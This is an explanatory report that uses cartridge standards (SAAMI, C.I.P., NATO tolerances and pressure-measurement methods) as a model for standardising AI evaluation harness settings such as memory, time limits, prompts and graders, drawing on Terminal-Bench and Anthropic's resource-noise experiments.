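# Cartridge standards as a model for AI evaluation standards: nominal values, tolerances and certified testing

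## What cartridge standards and AI evaluation harnesses are

A cartridge standard is a document that fixes the dimensions and performance of a type of ammunition and prescribes how to measure them. A cartridge is one complete round, with a case, a primer, a powder charge and a bullet. Different companies often make the cartridge and the gun, so they need to work from the same drawings for their products to fit together across brands and decades. Shooting Illustrated's *What Does SAAMI Acceptance Mean for a Cartridge?* (2020) gives the example of new .308 Winchester ammunition, which works in a 60-year-old .308 rifle.

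An AI evaluation harness is the software that gives test items to an AI model, collects its answers and scores them. The score depends partly on the harness, because rewording the questions or changing the rule for counting an answer as correct can change it. Ammunition makers have a similar problem when they measure pressure, because the reading depends on the barrel and the instrument. Their standards therefore prescribe the test equipment as well as the cartridge. No published work appears to develop the comparison between the two fields, so this report has to draw on the documents of each.

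### The three systems

The international commission C.I.P. and NATO both require official tests of cartridges. The American institute SAAMI does not require them. Its standards are voluntary and it certifies nothing, so a cartridge can have a standard name without any authority having tested and approved it.

SAAMI, the Sporting Arms and Ammunition Manufacturers' Institute, is the US arms and ammunition industry's own body. It dates its founding to January 1926, after Congress, through the Commerce Department, asked the industry to revive a technical society from the First World War. Brass, copper and lead were scarce, yet warehouses held more than 4,000 different shotshell loads and 350 rifle and pistol loads (a load is a specific combination of powder and projectile). Brands also used different names for shotshells of the same bore and length, according to American Rifleman's *SAAMI Celebrates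 100th Anniversary* (2026). The institute's first large project eliminated 95% of the shotshell loads and 70% of the rifle and pistol loads. Today it publishes a set of standards, including *Voluntary Industry Performance Standards for Pressure and Velocity of Centerfire Rifle Ammunition* (2025), which covers well over a hundred rifle cartridges. SAAMI does not test products, so anyone who wants to know whether a box of ammunition conforms has to ask the manufacturer.

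The C.I.P., whose French initials stand for the Permanent International Commission for the Proof of Small Arms, dates from 1914 and operates under a 1969 convention. Proof is an official firing test of a weapon or its ammunition. The commission selects the reference equipment for measuring gas pressure, sets the procedures for official tests, and works to standardise chamber dimensions. C.I.P.'s *Organisational Diagram* lists sixteen member states, most of them European. Each must have at least one proof house, which carries out the tests, and must put the commission's decisions into national law. According to C.I.P.'s *Ammunitions*, a firm needs approval for each type of ammunition it sells and must repeat the checks on every new batch.

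NATO standardises military ammunition through standardisation agreements, or STANAGs, so that one member's soldiers can fire another's cartridges. STANAG 4172, which covers the 5.56 mm rifle cartridge, dates from 1981, and its current edition (NATO, 2020) is a six-page cover for a separate technical specification. The test methods are in a 752-page manual, AEP-97 (NATO, 2020), which applies the same procedures across several calibres. In *NATO Small Arms Ammunition Interchangeability via Direct Evidence Testing*, Pellegrino and Kirkman (2011), then at NATO's North American test centre, justified a manual of this kind by explaining that separate manuals for each calibre had led to inconsistencies. A cartridge design has to pass tests at a NATO centre before its boxes may carry the alliance's symbol of interchangeability.

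The three bodies also differ in who chooses the numbers. In the American system, the designer of a new cartridge proposes its dimensions and pressure limits. Members of SAAMI's technical committee then have about six months to raise problems of safety, reliability and interchangeability before they vote. The standard as a whole goes through a wider process, which for the 2025 rifle standard ran from March 2022 to February 2025 and included two public reviews. A consensus body of 21 people voted on that revision. Only four of them sat as producers, and the others included staff of the FBI, a state crime laboratory and commercial test houses. The C.I.P. decides by majority vote of its national delegations, and each country then has six months to veto. At NATO, a group of national delegates writes the technical requirements. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in a year,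 so a standard for evaluation would need either a faster process than SAAMI's three-year revision or rules general enough to outlast the models.

### Nominal values and tolerances

A nominal value is the stated target for a dimension, a performance figure or a setting. A tolerance is the permitted departure from it, on one side or both. SAAMI's velocity tables, for example, list a "nominal lot mean velocity" for each load. A lot is a batch of cartridges that the maker produced under the same conditions and treats as one population for sampling. Anyone who later tests such ammunition with the prescribed equipment can expect a result within 90 feet per second (about 27 metres per second) of the listed figure. If the table lists 2,800 feet per second, any result from 2,710 to 2,890 is in tolerance.

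That tolerance applies only to measurements taken after manufacture with the prescribed equipment. SAAMI lets each manufacturer choose its own sample sizes and tighter or looser limits for production. The prescribed equipment includes a test barrel, which has closer dimensions than an ordinary gun's barrel and is used only to measure ammunition. SAAMI warns against expecting the listed velocities from a sporting rifle. The figure of 90 feet per second therefore describes a cartridge and a test method together, and it would mean little if the method were not specified.

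Some quantities, such as chamber pressure, have only an upper limit, for safety. Others have both an upper and a lower limit, such as headspace, the distance in a gun between the breech face and the surface on which the cartridge seats. An inspector checks headspace with two solid gauges of slightly different length. The breech should close on the shorter "go" gauge but not on the longer "no-go" gauge. The test shows that the headspace lies between two lengths, which is enough to decide whether to ship the gun, though it doesn't give the exact measurement. The gauges wear, so the inspector has to check them too.

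### The path of one test item through a harness

*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 57 harnesses as software and distinguishes the harness from the benchmark. A benchmark consists of the tasks, data, reference answers and scoring metric. The harness runs the test, from calling the model to reporting the result. The paper divides this work into five stages: provisioning, specification, execution, assessment and reporting.

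Suppose a school mathematics benchmark includes the question "If three pens cost 2 dollars, how much do twelve pens cost?" The benchmark supplies the question and the reference answer, 8. Whoever configures the harness decides nearly everything else, and those decisions are the harness settings.

Before the harness can send the question to the model, someone has to install the harness and its supporting libraries and give it credentials for the model. The software versions are the first settings. Only 12 of the 57 harnesses come with a container image, a packaged copy of the whole software environment, so most users assemble that environment themselves. Next the user specifies the model, the dataset and the grader, which is the rule, program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. The exact version of the model matters because a developer can change the model while keeping its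 product name. Of 16,560 problems that users and developers had reported on the code-hosting site GitHub, Zhao and colleagues traced 41.4% to this specification stage.

The harness then builds the prompt, the text the model receives, by putting the question into a template. The template may add an instruction ("solve the problem step by step"), a required answer format, or a few worked examples. Prompt wording, answer format and the number of examples are three more settings.

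The prompt comes with instructions for generating a reply. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it has a probability for every possible next token. At a sampling temperature of zero, the model picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures it picks less likely tokens more often, so the same question can get different replies on different runs. The user also sets the number of attempts at each question, a token budget that caps the length of the reply, and often a time limit. A model that reasons at length may run out of tokens before it answers.

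Suppose the model does finish, and correctly replies that twelve pens are four groups of three, so they cost 4 × 2 = 8 dollars, or about 67 cents each. The harness then has to find the answer in the text, and the score for this same reply depends on how it does so. If the extraction rule takes the last number, it finds 67, and the item scores zero. If the rule looks for a number after the word "Answer", it finds nothing, and the item also scores zero unless the harness records it as missing. A second language model acting as grader would probably read the whole sentence and give the point.

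Most harnesses can apply a fixed rule of this sort (89.5% in the sample), and 61.4% let the user set up a judge, usually another model. Zhao and colleagues place the scoring metric in the benchmark, but the code that applies it is in the harness, and a mistake in that code changes the score just as a mistake by the model does. Such mistakes are also hard to notice. Ordinary software tests pass or fail, but a fault in a harness may only shift an average by a point or two, so the result still looks plausible.

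The last step combines the item scores. If the benchmark has 500 questions and the model gets 310 right, the harness reports 62%. When the model attempts each question several times, the user must choose how to count the attempts, since "right on average" and "right at least once" give different totals. Nearly every harness can compute an average, but only 13 of the 57 can estimate its uncertainty.

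Tests of AI agents add more settings. In these tests, the model works through a task in many steps, such as fixing a bug in a program. The harness therefore needs a scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and controls when it stops. The choice of tools and the computing resources can determine whether the model finishes the task. Fewer than a third of the harnesses in the sample support this kind of repeated interaction. Agent harnesses most need standardising because the strongest current models do much of their work as agents, but they are less common and less settled than other harnesses.

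### Product, procedure and report

A standard can set rules for the product, the test procedure or the report, and cartridge standards cover all three. The product rules consist of the cartridge and chamber drawings, the velocities and the pressure limits. The procedure rules cover how to mount the barrel, calibrate the instrument and fire the shots. SAAMI's rifle standard has separate sections for product characteristics, procedures, equipment and the high-pressure loads used to test guns. NATO puts the product and procedure rules in different documents. According to Pellegrino and Kirkman, the agreement on a cartridge contains its drawings and performance requirements, while the manual contains the test methods, sample sizes and acceptance criteria.

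These documents also contain less prominent rules for reporting results. SAAMI reserves the unit "psi" for pressures measured with an electronic sensor and uses "copper units of pressure" for readings from an older method that crushes a small copper cylinder, so a reader can tell from the unit which instrument produced the number. AI scores seldom come with comparable information, since "62%" has the same unit whatever the prompt, token budget or grader.

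An AI evaluation standard based on the cartridge model would cover the test procedure and the report, not the AI model itself. A cartridge maker aims at the nominal velocity, and a lot well above it is as much out of tolerance as one well below, because a faster bullet can fly beyond its expected maximum range. By contrast, nobody aims to build an AI model that scores 62%, and one that scores 80% is not defective. A government might one day set a ceiling on some dangerous ability, which would be a product rule, but it could not enforce the ceiling without first settling how to measure the ability. An AI laboratory's claim to conform to the standard would therefore be about its evaluation, and the tolerances would apply to the harness settings and to the agreement between laboratories that test the same model.

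The firearms industry body SAAMI recently produced a testing standard for silencers, which is a closer precedent for AI evaluation standards than the industry's cartridge standards are. The Firearm Blog's *Silencer Saturday #393* recommends it to buyers who chose a silencer for its decibel rating, were disappointed, and then found in the fine print that the seller had picked a test gun to make the number look good. The standard provides a common test for silencers that still differ from one another. An AI developer that picks the prompt and token budget under which its own model does best is doing much the same thing as that seller.

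Leaving the product open has a drawback. The product rules ensure that every .308 cartridge within its limits fits the .308 test barrel, so the people who wrote the test procedure could take that fit for granted. There is no such guarantee for AI models. One model may need its tools in a format that another handles badly, or need ten times as many tokens to reach an answer, so a single fixed setting can suit one model and handicap another.

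## Which harness settings can be given a tolerance

Tolerances in a cartridge standard make parts from different companies fit together and keep a measured result close to a published figure. Some harness settings can have tolerances for the same two purposes. Others, such as the wording of a prompt, have no scale for measuring a departure, so a standard can only fix them exactly.

### Maximum cartridge and minimum chamber

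An ammunition company and a rifle company can make parts that fit without ever comparing them. For most dimensions, SAAMI sets a maximum size for the cartridge and a minimum size for the chamber, the space at the rear of the barrel that holds it. SAAMI's *300 Winchester Magnum*, an older drawing, is headed with the name of this method, "Maximum cartridge / minimum chamber".

The .308 Winchester case may be at most 2.015 inches long and up to 0.020 inch shorter than that. The matching part of the chamber must be at least 2.025 inches long and may be up to 0.015 inch longer. The longest permitted case in the shortest permitted chamber therefore has 2.025 − 2.015 = 0.010 inch to spare, and the shortest case in the longest chamber has 2.040 − 1.995 = 0.045 inch. Every conforming pair has a clearance within that range. The minimum clearance in diameter near the base of the case is much smaller,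 about a thousandth of an inch, because the case may be at most 0.4703 inch across and the chamber must be at least 0.4714 inch.

Headspace is an exception. The .308 case stops against the chamber at its shoulder, where it narrows towards the neck. The largest cartridge measures 1.634 inches to that point and the smallest chamber measures 1.630, so they overlap by 0.004 inch. Brass is soft enough for the closing breech to squeeze the case by that much. The chamber also has a maximum here, 1.640 inches, because too much room would let the case stretch when the gun fires.

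Memory in a test of AI agents works much like a chamber dimension. A chamber must be large enough for the largest permitted cartridge, and the laboratory running the test must supply at least the maximum memory that the task's author assumes a solution will need. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) presents 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal, each with its own environment and tests. When the maintainers revised the set as version 2.1 in May, they found eight tasks whose resource limits were too small for at least one valid approach to finish consistently.

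The velocity tolerance has a different purpose. No other part has to fit a bullet's speed, so SAAMI allows 90 feet per second above or below the nominal value for every cartridge. That is 9% for the slowest load of the .44-40 Winchester, at 1,000 feet per second, and 2% for the fastest load of the .22-250 Remington, at 4,450. The ranges for two loads can also overlap. SAAMI lists .308 loads with a 150-grain bullet at both 2,800 and 2,900 feet per second, so a result of 2,850 is in tolerance for either. A flat figure is easy to apply, but SAAMI's explanation of its velocity data doesn't include a derivation for it. An AI standard doesn't have a century of practice to support it, so it would need to include the basis for its tolerances.

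### Continuous and discrete settings

A tolerance only makes sense for a setting with a scale, such as memory, time, token budget or sampling temperature. Memory, for example, can be set to values between 4 and 8 gigabytes, and a small change usually has a small effect on the score.

Prompt text has no numerical scale on which to set a tolerance. The number of characters that differ between two prompts does not predict the effect of the change. Deleting the word "not" removes three letters and can reverse a question, while a more polite wording may change fifty letters without affecting the result. Grader versions have the same problem, since version 2.1 is not necessarily stricter than 2.0 or more lenient than 2.2. For these discrete settings, a standard can require one exact value or list the values it approves.

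Cartridge standards have discrete choices too. SAAMI warns against firing 5.56 mm ammunition in a barrel marked for .223 Remington, although the two cartridges look alike. The .223 barrel has a shorter throat, the stretch before the rifling begins, and a 5.56 mm round may produce more pressure in it. The marking shows which of the two designs a barrel has, and no tolerance covers the difference between them.

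| Setting | Kind | How a standard could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and processors | Continuous | A guaranteed minimum and an upper limit for each task |
| Time limit | Continuous | A minimum, or a nominal value if speed is part of the test |
| Token budget | Continuous | A minimum that covers the model with the longest replies |
| Sampling temperature | Continuous | A nominal value with a tolerance (upwards only from zero) |
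| Reasoning effort | Discrete levels | A named level, with the tokens used on record |
| Prompt text and answer-extraction rule | Discrete | The exact text or code |
| Grader | Discrete | One pinned version |
| Tool list and scaffold | Discrete | One pinned version or an approved list |

Reasoning effort is hard to give a tolerance because the amount of reasoning is continuous but the user cannot set it directly. Instead, many agent programs let the user choose a label such as "high" or "max". Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a results page from a data company that supports the benchmark, notes that these labels are part of the agent software, not the benchmark. In Snorkel AI's results, GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 both ran at "max", but GPT-6.1 Sol used 1.5 billion tokens for the whole benchmark and Sonnet 5.5 used 19.4 billion. A standard that required "max" would therefore not fix the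 amount of reasoning.

Pinning can also fail without anyone changing a setting. Terminal-Bench 2.0 pinned the software image for every task, but the agents had internet access and some tasks relied on outside software. By version 2.1, its builders had found nine tasks whose outside dependencies had changed.

Changes of this kind are unavoidable in a benchmark that people maintain, so Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers that indicate what users should do with their old results. If the first number changes, users must run the test again, because the maintainers have altered something the agent encounters, such as a prompt, a tool or a memory limit. If the second number changes, they can keep the agent's work but must grade it again. If only the third changes, the old scores remain valid. SAAMI has less need for such a scheme because cartridges made to a new drawing of the .308 must still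 fit the rifles people already own.

### Deriving a tolerance from the score

Benchmarks often fix continuous settings, such as time limits, at exact values too. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted what looked like the best result on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. The company had given its agent, OB-1, 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks had a limit of five. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that this raised the limit on 75 tasks, lowered it on three and left two unchanged. The maintainers replaced the score with a footnote until the company reran the test with the correct limits, and OB-1 came first again. They were right to insist, because six times the permitted time is a large departure. But they had no rule for small departures, such as allowing five minutes and ten seconds for a five-minute task.

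The people writing a standard can derive a tolerance for a harness setting by first choosing the most it may shift a model's score, say d percentage points. They then run the test at several values of the setting and plot the average score against it. The tolerance is the range around the nominal value where the average score stays within d points of the average at the nominal value.

If the plot is close to a straight line, the tolerance t follows from its slope:

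t = d / |slope|

The slope is how many points the score changes per unit of the setting, and the vertical bars mean that its sign doesn't matter. Suppose the nominal memory is 8 gigabytes, each extra gigabyte adds half a point, and d is 1 point. Then t = 1 / 0.5 = 2, and a laboratory may use anything from 6 to 10 gigabytes. If the score falls by 4 points per unit of temperature, t = 1 / 4 = 0.25, and a nominal temperature of 0.7 may vary from 0.45 to 0.95. These numbers are illustrations, but a benchmark's maintainers could measure the real slopes. Scores from two laboratories at opposite ends of a tolerance may differ by 2d, just as two conforming velocity tests may differ by 180 feet per second.

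As memory increases, the score usually climbs steeply while tasks are short of memory and then levels off. Suppose a model scores 58% with 6 gigabytes, 60% with 8 and 60.5% with anything from 12 to 32. With a nominal value of 8 and a d of 1 point, the laboratory may use anything from about 7 gigabytes, where the score is 59%, up to at least 32. This is close to a minimum chamber dimension, with a strict lower limit and plenty of room above it.

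The choice of d depends on which score differences readers want to interpret. In Snorkel AI's results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol are tied at 58.2% and Fable 5.1 has 57.9%. Variation between identical runs already gives each score a margin of about 3 points, so readers can't infer much from their order. A harness effect of one point could also put any of the three ahead. A d of 1 point would add modestly to the uncertainty from run-to-run variation, while a d of 5 points would exceed it.

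### Adding several tolerances

A harness has many settings, and their effects on the score add up. If the tolerances for memory, time and temperature each allow the score to shift by up to one point, the worst case is a three-point shift, which happens when all three settings move the score in the same direction.

Engineers often use a less pessimistic estimate, the root-sum-square. They square each effect, add the squares and take the square root, which here gives √(1² + 1² + 1²) = √3, or about 1.7 points. This assumes the departures are independent, so some cancel others. The assumption is reasonable for many manufactured parts. For example, the machine that trims a cartridge case to length has no connection with the one that measures out the powder.

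It is less reasonable for an evaluation, where one team chooses all the settings and may want its own model to do well. That team can set each one at the favourable end of its tolerance. The departures also stay the same from run to run, so repeating the test does not average them out. An AI standard should therefore use the worst-case sum unless someone with no interest in the result chooses the settings.

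Each setting's tolerance shrinks as more settings share the allowed shift in score. If three settings together may shift the score by one point, each gets a third of a point under the worst-case rule and about 0.58 under the root-sum-square rule. The memory tolerance in the linear example then falls from 2 gigabytes to 0.67 or 1.15 gigabytes, respectively. With ten settings, the worst-case share is a tenth of a point and the memory tolerance is 0.2 gigabytes. It is then simpler to pin most settings, even continuous ones, and reserve tolerances for those that a laboratory cannot control exactly.

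Both ways of adding assume that the effect of one setting doesn't depend on the others. Suppose that some tasks require a large software library, which takes extra memory to install and extra time to use. Raising only the memory limit doesn't change the score, because the agent runs out of time, and raising only the time limit doesn't change it either, because the installation crashes. Someone who tested the settings one at a time would find that both slopes are zero and allow any value for either setting. A laboratory that raised both could then gain five points, although both formulas give a change of zero.

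The effect of a time limit can depend on the scaffold. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares two scaffolds, Codex and Terminus-2, on Terminal-Bench 2.1. At the standard time limits, OpenAI's models scored much higher with Codex, but tests with limits extended up to 32 times showed that most of the gap came from the time budget. In the same paper, timeouts ended 68% of the failed attempts with one scaffold and 18% with another. Extra time therefore helps some scaffolds more than others, and a time tolerance derived with one may be wrong for the next. Terminal-Bench 3.0 adds another interaction because its harness tells the agent how long it has, so changing the time limit also changes the prompt.

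The maintainers can partly address this by running the benchmark once with every continuous setting at its least generous permitted value and once with every one at its most generous. If the two scores differ by more than the total allowance, the tolerances are too wide. Two runs are enough only if a more generous setting never lowers the score. Otherwise, for three settings, the maintainers need to test all eight combinations of these extremes, each several times and on several models.

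### Anthropic's resource experiment

The AI company Anthropic measured this kind of sensitivity in 2026, after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 failed to match the official leaderboard. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the mismatch to how Anthropic's computers enforced memory and processor limits. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of the machine. The operator sets both the allocation that the machine guarantees the container and the hard limit beyond which the machine kills it. Terminal-Bench recommended one figure per task, and Anthropic had used it for both settings, so its system killed any container that needed slightly more memory than recommended, even briefly. The official leaderboard used a system that allowed short peaks.

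As many as 6% of tasks were failing from infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource configurations, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The strictest configuration, which it calls 1x, used the recommended resources as both the guaranteed minimum and the limit. The others gave progressively more headroom, and the last had no cap.

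| Configuration | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x (strict) | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | Within noise (p = 0.40) |
| Uncapped | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to about three times the recommendation, extra resources prevented crashes without reliably raising the score. The p-value of 0.40 means that if resources had no effect, chance would produce a score difference at least as large as the one observed about 40% of the time. Most of the agents whose containers crashed at 1x were not on the way to a correct solution, so with more resources they mostly failed without crashing.

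Beyond 3x, the agents began to solve more tasks. The success rate rose by almost 4 points, while infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6. With looser limits, an agent could install large software packages, start resource-intensive processes and run test suites that need a lot of memory. This made the uncapped test easier than the strict one, although the tasks were identical.

Models also differ in how much they benefit from looser limits. One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others succeed under the same limit by writing the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library. With a looser limit, the first approach can work too. Anthropic found that the effect had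 the same direction across its own models but varied in size, and it had not rigorously tested other companies' models. A tolerance should therefore be based on the steepest slope among the models that people want to compare, not on the slope of a single model.

The effect also depends on the benchmark. Anthropic ran a second experiment, with 227 problems and ten attempts at each, on SWE-bench, a set of bug-fixing tasks that need fewer resources. Increasing memory to five times the baseline raised the score by only 1.54 points.

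Anthropic proposes giving each task a guaranteed resource allocation, the floor, and a higher limit, the ceiling, at which the machine kills the container. Between the two, a container can use any spare capacity on the machine. The benchmark's maintainers should set the floor and ceiling so that scores at each are within noise of each other. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the floor met that condition and cut infrastructure errors by about two thirds. Anthropic expects the multiplier to differ between benchmarks and wants maintainers to report it.

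This is close to the rule of allowing d points, except that statistical noise takes the place of d. That is a weakness, because a small experiment is noisy and so will show no significant difference over a wide range, which leads to a wide tolerance. A larger experiment on the same benchmark might reveal a difference and lead to a narrower one. Anthropic's scores varied by just under 2 points over the moderate range of configurations. If that spread is real, a ceiling of 3x is acceptable for a standard that allows 2 points but too high for one that allows 1. It is safer to fix d first and then run enough repeats to show that the difference between floor and ceiling is smaller than d.

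Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until they know that the resource configurations match. Matching configurations would not remove every difference, because its staff also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day. They did not measure the effect, but the cause is probably that the service that supplies the model's replies slows down when it is busy. No harness has a setting for that, so Anthropic suggests running a test at several times and on several days.

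### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits

Terminal-Bench set limits task by task until August 2026, when it adopted Anthropic's method. In version 2.1, time limits ranged from 600 to 12,000 seconds, processors from one to four and memory from 2,048 to 8,192 megabytes, according to *A²E* (2026), a paper on auditing agents. Version 3.0 introduced 74 harder tasks, some with budgets too small for the work. Justin Bauer, who reviews tasks for the benchmark, explains in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) that these faults were hard to see in advance. A single failed attempt looks the same whether a task is difficult or impossible under its limits. The maintainers found the general shortage only when they examined what agents had done across all the tasks.

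For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources and then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's report, ran the calibration experiments. The new version provides more processors and memory, and gives every task the same eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models now rarely or never reach. Most of the remaining errors come from models that refuse a task or exceed the maximum reply length.

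An eight-hour limit works like a minimum chamber dimension. A laboratory that allowed ten hours would get nearly the same scores for those models, so the limit needs no close upper tolerance. The disadvantages are that slow agents are no longer penalized and that the benchmark can be expensive to run. In Snorkel AI's results, a complete run of the 66 tasks cost between about $100 and $9,600.

The most expensive run, by Anthropic's Sonnet 5, was the exception to the calibration. The model used 21.6 billion tokens, against 6.5 billion for the larger Opus 5, and still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its reply limit, so both limits were still part of what the test measured. The maintainers had not switched on a setting that allows replies of up to 128,000 tokens, which might have helped.

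The effect of the new limits on the scores is hard to isolate because version 4.0 also removed eight tasks and revised about twenty others. GPT-5.6 Sol led Fable 5 by 34.4% to 33.8% on version 3.0, while Fable 5 leads by 44.5% to 37.3% on version 4.0. This change in order may have little to do with resources. Rerunning the unchanged tasks under the old and new limits would separate the effect of the limits from that of the task changes.

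*AGIBenchmark* (2026) calculates its time limits from the slowest model instead of finding them by experiment, much as a chamber's minimum size is set by the largest cartridge it must accept. The slowest of its fifteen configurations produced 6.9 tokens per second. The limit for a task is at least 1.5 times as long as that model needs to read the longest prompt and use its whole output budget. With a budget of 20,000 tokens, for example, writing alone would take about 48 minutes, so the limit would be at least 72 minutes. The benchmark's token limits were set without knowing how many tokens the most demanding model needed. Two days after the researchers dropped a plan to calibrate these limits, they had to raise two of them because they were cutting off successful work by models that reason at length.

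Any limit based on current models will eventually be unsuitable for a newer one. *Benchmarks as Software* therefore recommends setting a justified minimum budget and testing how sensitive scores are to the budget. At the largest budgets in that study, few runs timed out except those of small models, and agents failed most of the remaining unsolved tasks for other reasons.

Some benchmarks set a tight limit on purpose. *AgentSLABench* (2026) gives an agent 180 seconds and 8 gigabytes to choose a substitute for a retail product, because a shop would need the decision in real time. It counts an overrun as a failure. *TML-Bench* (2026) tests data-analysis agents at 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds, because producing a quick first model and improving one step by step are different abilities. Scores are expected to differ across these budgets, so a standard should treat them as three approved values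 and require a score for each. TML-Bench still allows a small grace period at the end of each run, because its harness cannot time the cut-off exactly.

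## Why two test setups give different numbers

Two laboratories can keep every setting within its tolerance and still report different numbers if they measure in different ways. Ammunition makers measure chamber pressure with two kinds of instrument. No formula converts readings from one into readings from the other, so they give each instrument its own unit. AI evaluations have a similar problem with the rules that turn a model's replies into a score.

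### The copper crusher and the transducer

The older instrument, the copper crusher, uses a test barrel with a hole through its wall into the chamber. The operator seals the hole with an oiled cup called a gas check, inserts a piston behind it and loads the cartridge. A copper cylinder 0.4 inch long goes on top of the piston, and an anvil holds it there. When the cartridge fires, the gas punches a disc out of the brass case and drives the piston outwards, which permanently shortens the cylinder. The operator measures the remaining length and looks up the pressure in the tarage table supplied with that lot of cylinders. Tightening the anvil too hard can compress the copper before the shot and spoil the reading.

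SAAMI prefers the newer instrument, a piezoelectric transducer, which produces an electric charge under pressure. It sits flush with the inside wall of the chamber, so the gas presses on it through the side of the cartridge case. An amplifier turns the charge into a voltage, and a meter records the highest voltage.

The laboratory first has to find out how much charge corresponds to how much pressure. It puts an empty case and the sensor in a fixture, raises the pressure of a hydraulic fluid in steps of 5,000 psi, usually from 35,000 to 60,000, and records the charge at each step. After repeating this with at least five cases, it fits a straight line to the averages:

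Q = mP + q

Here Q is the charge, P is the pressure, m is the slope and q is the intercept. If m is 0.1 and q is −200, for example, the sensor produces no charge until the pressure reaches 2,000 psi. A shot that produces a charge of 5,000 then has a peak pressure of (5,000 + 200) / 0.1 = 52,000 psi. In a final check with a fresh case, the result should be within 1.5% of the hydraulic gauge's reading.

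The calibration holds for only one kind of cartridge case. The brass lies between the gas and the sensor, so a laboratory has to recalibrate when it changes ammunition brands. AI harnesses make a similar adjustment when they put each question into the chat format a particular model expects. But they have no equivalent of the hydraulic gauge, because nobody can apply a known amount of ability to a harness and check the score.

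### No conversion between CUP and psi

For many cartridges, SAAMI publishes one pressure limit in copper units of pressure (CUP) for tests with a crusher, and another in pounds per square inch (psi) for tests with a transducer. Each limit is a Maximum Average Pressure, the highest average pressure to which a manufacturer should load the cartridge.

| Cartridge | Limit in CUP | Limit in psi | psi divided by CUP |
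|---|---|---|---|
| .223 Remington | 52,000 | 55,000 | 1.06 |
| .308 Winchester | 52,000 | 62,000 | 1.19 |
| .270 Winchester | 52,000 | 65,000 | 1.25 |
| .284 Winchester | 54,000 | 56,000 | 1.04 |
| .30 Carbine | 40,000 | 40,000 | 1.00 |
| 7.62×39 | 50,000 | 45,000 | 0.90 |

The first three cartridges have the same limit of 52,000 CUP but three different limits in psi, so neither a constant ratio nor any other formula that uses only the CUP figure can give the correct psi limit for all three. Applying the .270's ratio to the 7.62×39 would give 50,000 × 1.25 = 62,500 psi, which is 17,500 psi above the real limit.

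The choice of unit can even change which of two cartridges has the higher pressure limit. The .284 Winchester has a higher limit than the .270 Winchester in CUP, but its limit in psi is 9,000 lower.

The usual explanation is that copper takes time to deform, so the final length of the cylinder depends on how long the pressure lasts as well as on its peak, and different cartridges have differently shaped pressure curves. The table doesn't prove this, because it contains limits and not paired readings from the same shots. Some of the spread may come from how the industry chose each limit. Either way, a manufacturer can't check a reading in one unit against a limit in the other.

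### The .223 Remington and the 5.56 mm NATO

CUP is an unusual unit, so readers will at least suspect that it has a special meaning. People also use psi for tyres and water pipes, so readers who see a psi figure quoted outside SAAMI's standard can easily miss that the unit implies a particular instrument.

This complicates comparisons of the .223 Remington with the 5.56 mm NATO cartridge. SAAMI's 55,000 psi for the .223 refers to pressure measured through the case wall. NATO also uses an electronic sensor, but mounts it ahead of the case mouth, the open end that holds the bullet. According to WordDisk, a site that reproduces Wikipedia articles, this position avoids the need to drill a hole in each case, as the C.I.P.'s method requires. But the pressure rises much faster there, which makes the sensor oscillate, at about 200 kilohertz for one common model. Laboratories filter out the oscillation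 electronically, which slightly changes the measured peak, and engineers disagree about which filter to use.

The difference between a NATO pressure for the 5.56 mm and 55,000 psi therefore does not show how much more powerful the military round is. It combines any real difference in the ammunition with the effect of measuring pressure at a different point. Converting both figures to the same unit does not remove that effect.

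The US Army had to separate differences in measurement from differences in ammunition when it designed a new proof cartridge, a deliberately overloaded round for testing new weapons. It had been using the commercial .223 proof load since its stock of an older military design ran out. Grego, Gandy and colleagues (2016) listed "Different Pressure Standard" and "Pressure Too Low" as separate faults of the commercial load in their slides *5.56mm High Pressure Test Cartridge Development*. They compared the proof loads with the highest-pressure service ammunition by measuring all of them at the case mouth. A shortfall in the commercial load on that shared scale could be attributed to the ammunition, and the Army responded with a new cartridge, the M197A1.

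### What disturbs a pressure reading

Readings can also differ between two laboratories that use the same type of instrument. SAAMI lists 23 possible causes for the crusher and 20 for the transducer, many of them shared, and groups them under instrumentation, ammunition and procedure. The instrumentation causes include barrel erosion, the force of the firing pin's blow and the location of the sensor or piston hole. The ammunition causes are the cartridge's condition, its temperature and the position of the powder inside it.

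The test procedure controls many of these factors. The operator turns each cartridge slowly end over end, then slides it into the chamber with the primer end low, so that the powder settles against the primer. The ammunition should be between 60 and 80 °F (about 16 to 27 °C). The operator fires one to three warming shots, which do not count, before each series and cleans the barrel after every ten-round test. SAAMI doesn't state how much each factor changes the reading. Reference ammunition, with known pressure and velocity, helps detect any remaining error.

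Some faults produce a believable number unrelated to the cartridge. Laboratories measure velocity by timing the bullet between two light-sensitive screens. If the bullet is slower than sound, the muzzle blast can reach the screens first and trigger both. The equipment then shows the speed of sound, about 1,120 feet per second. One .300 Blackout load has a nominal velocity of 1,040 feet per second and a tolerance of 90, so the false reading would be within tolerance. SAAMI recommends a rigid shield in front of the first screen to reduce this risk.

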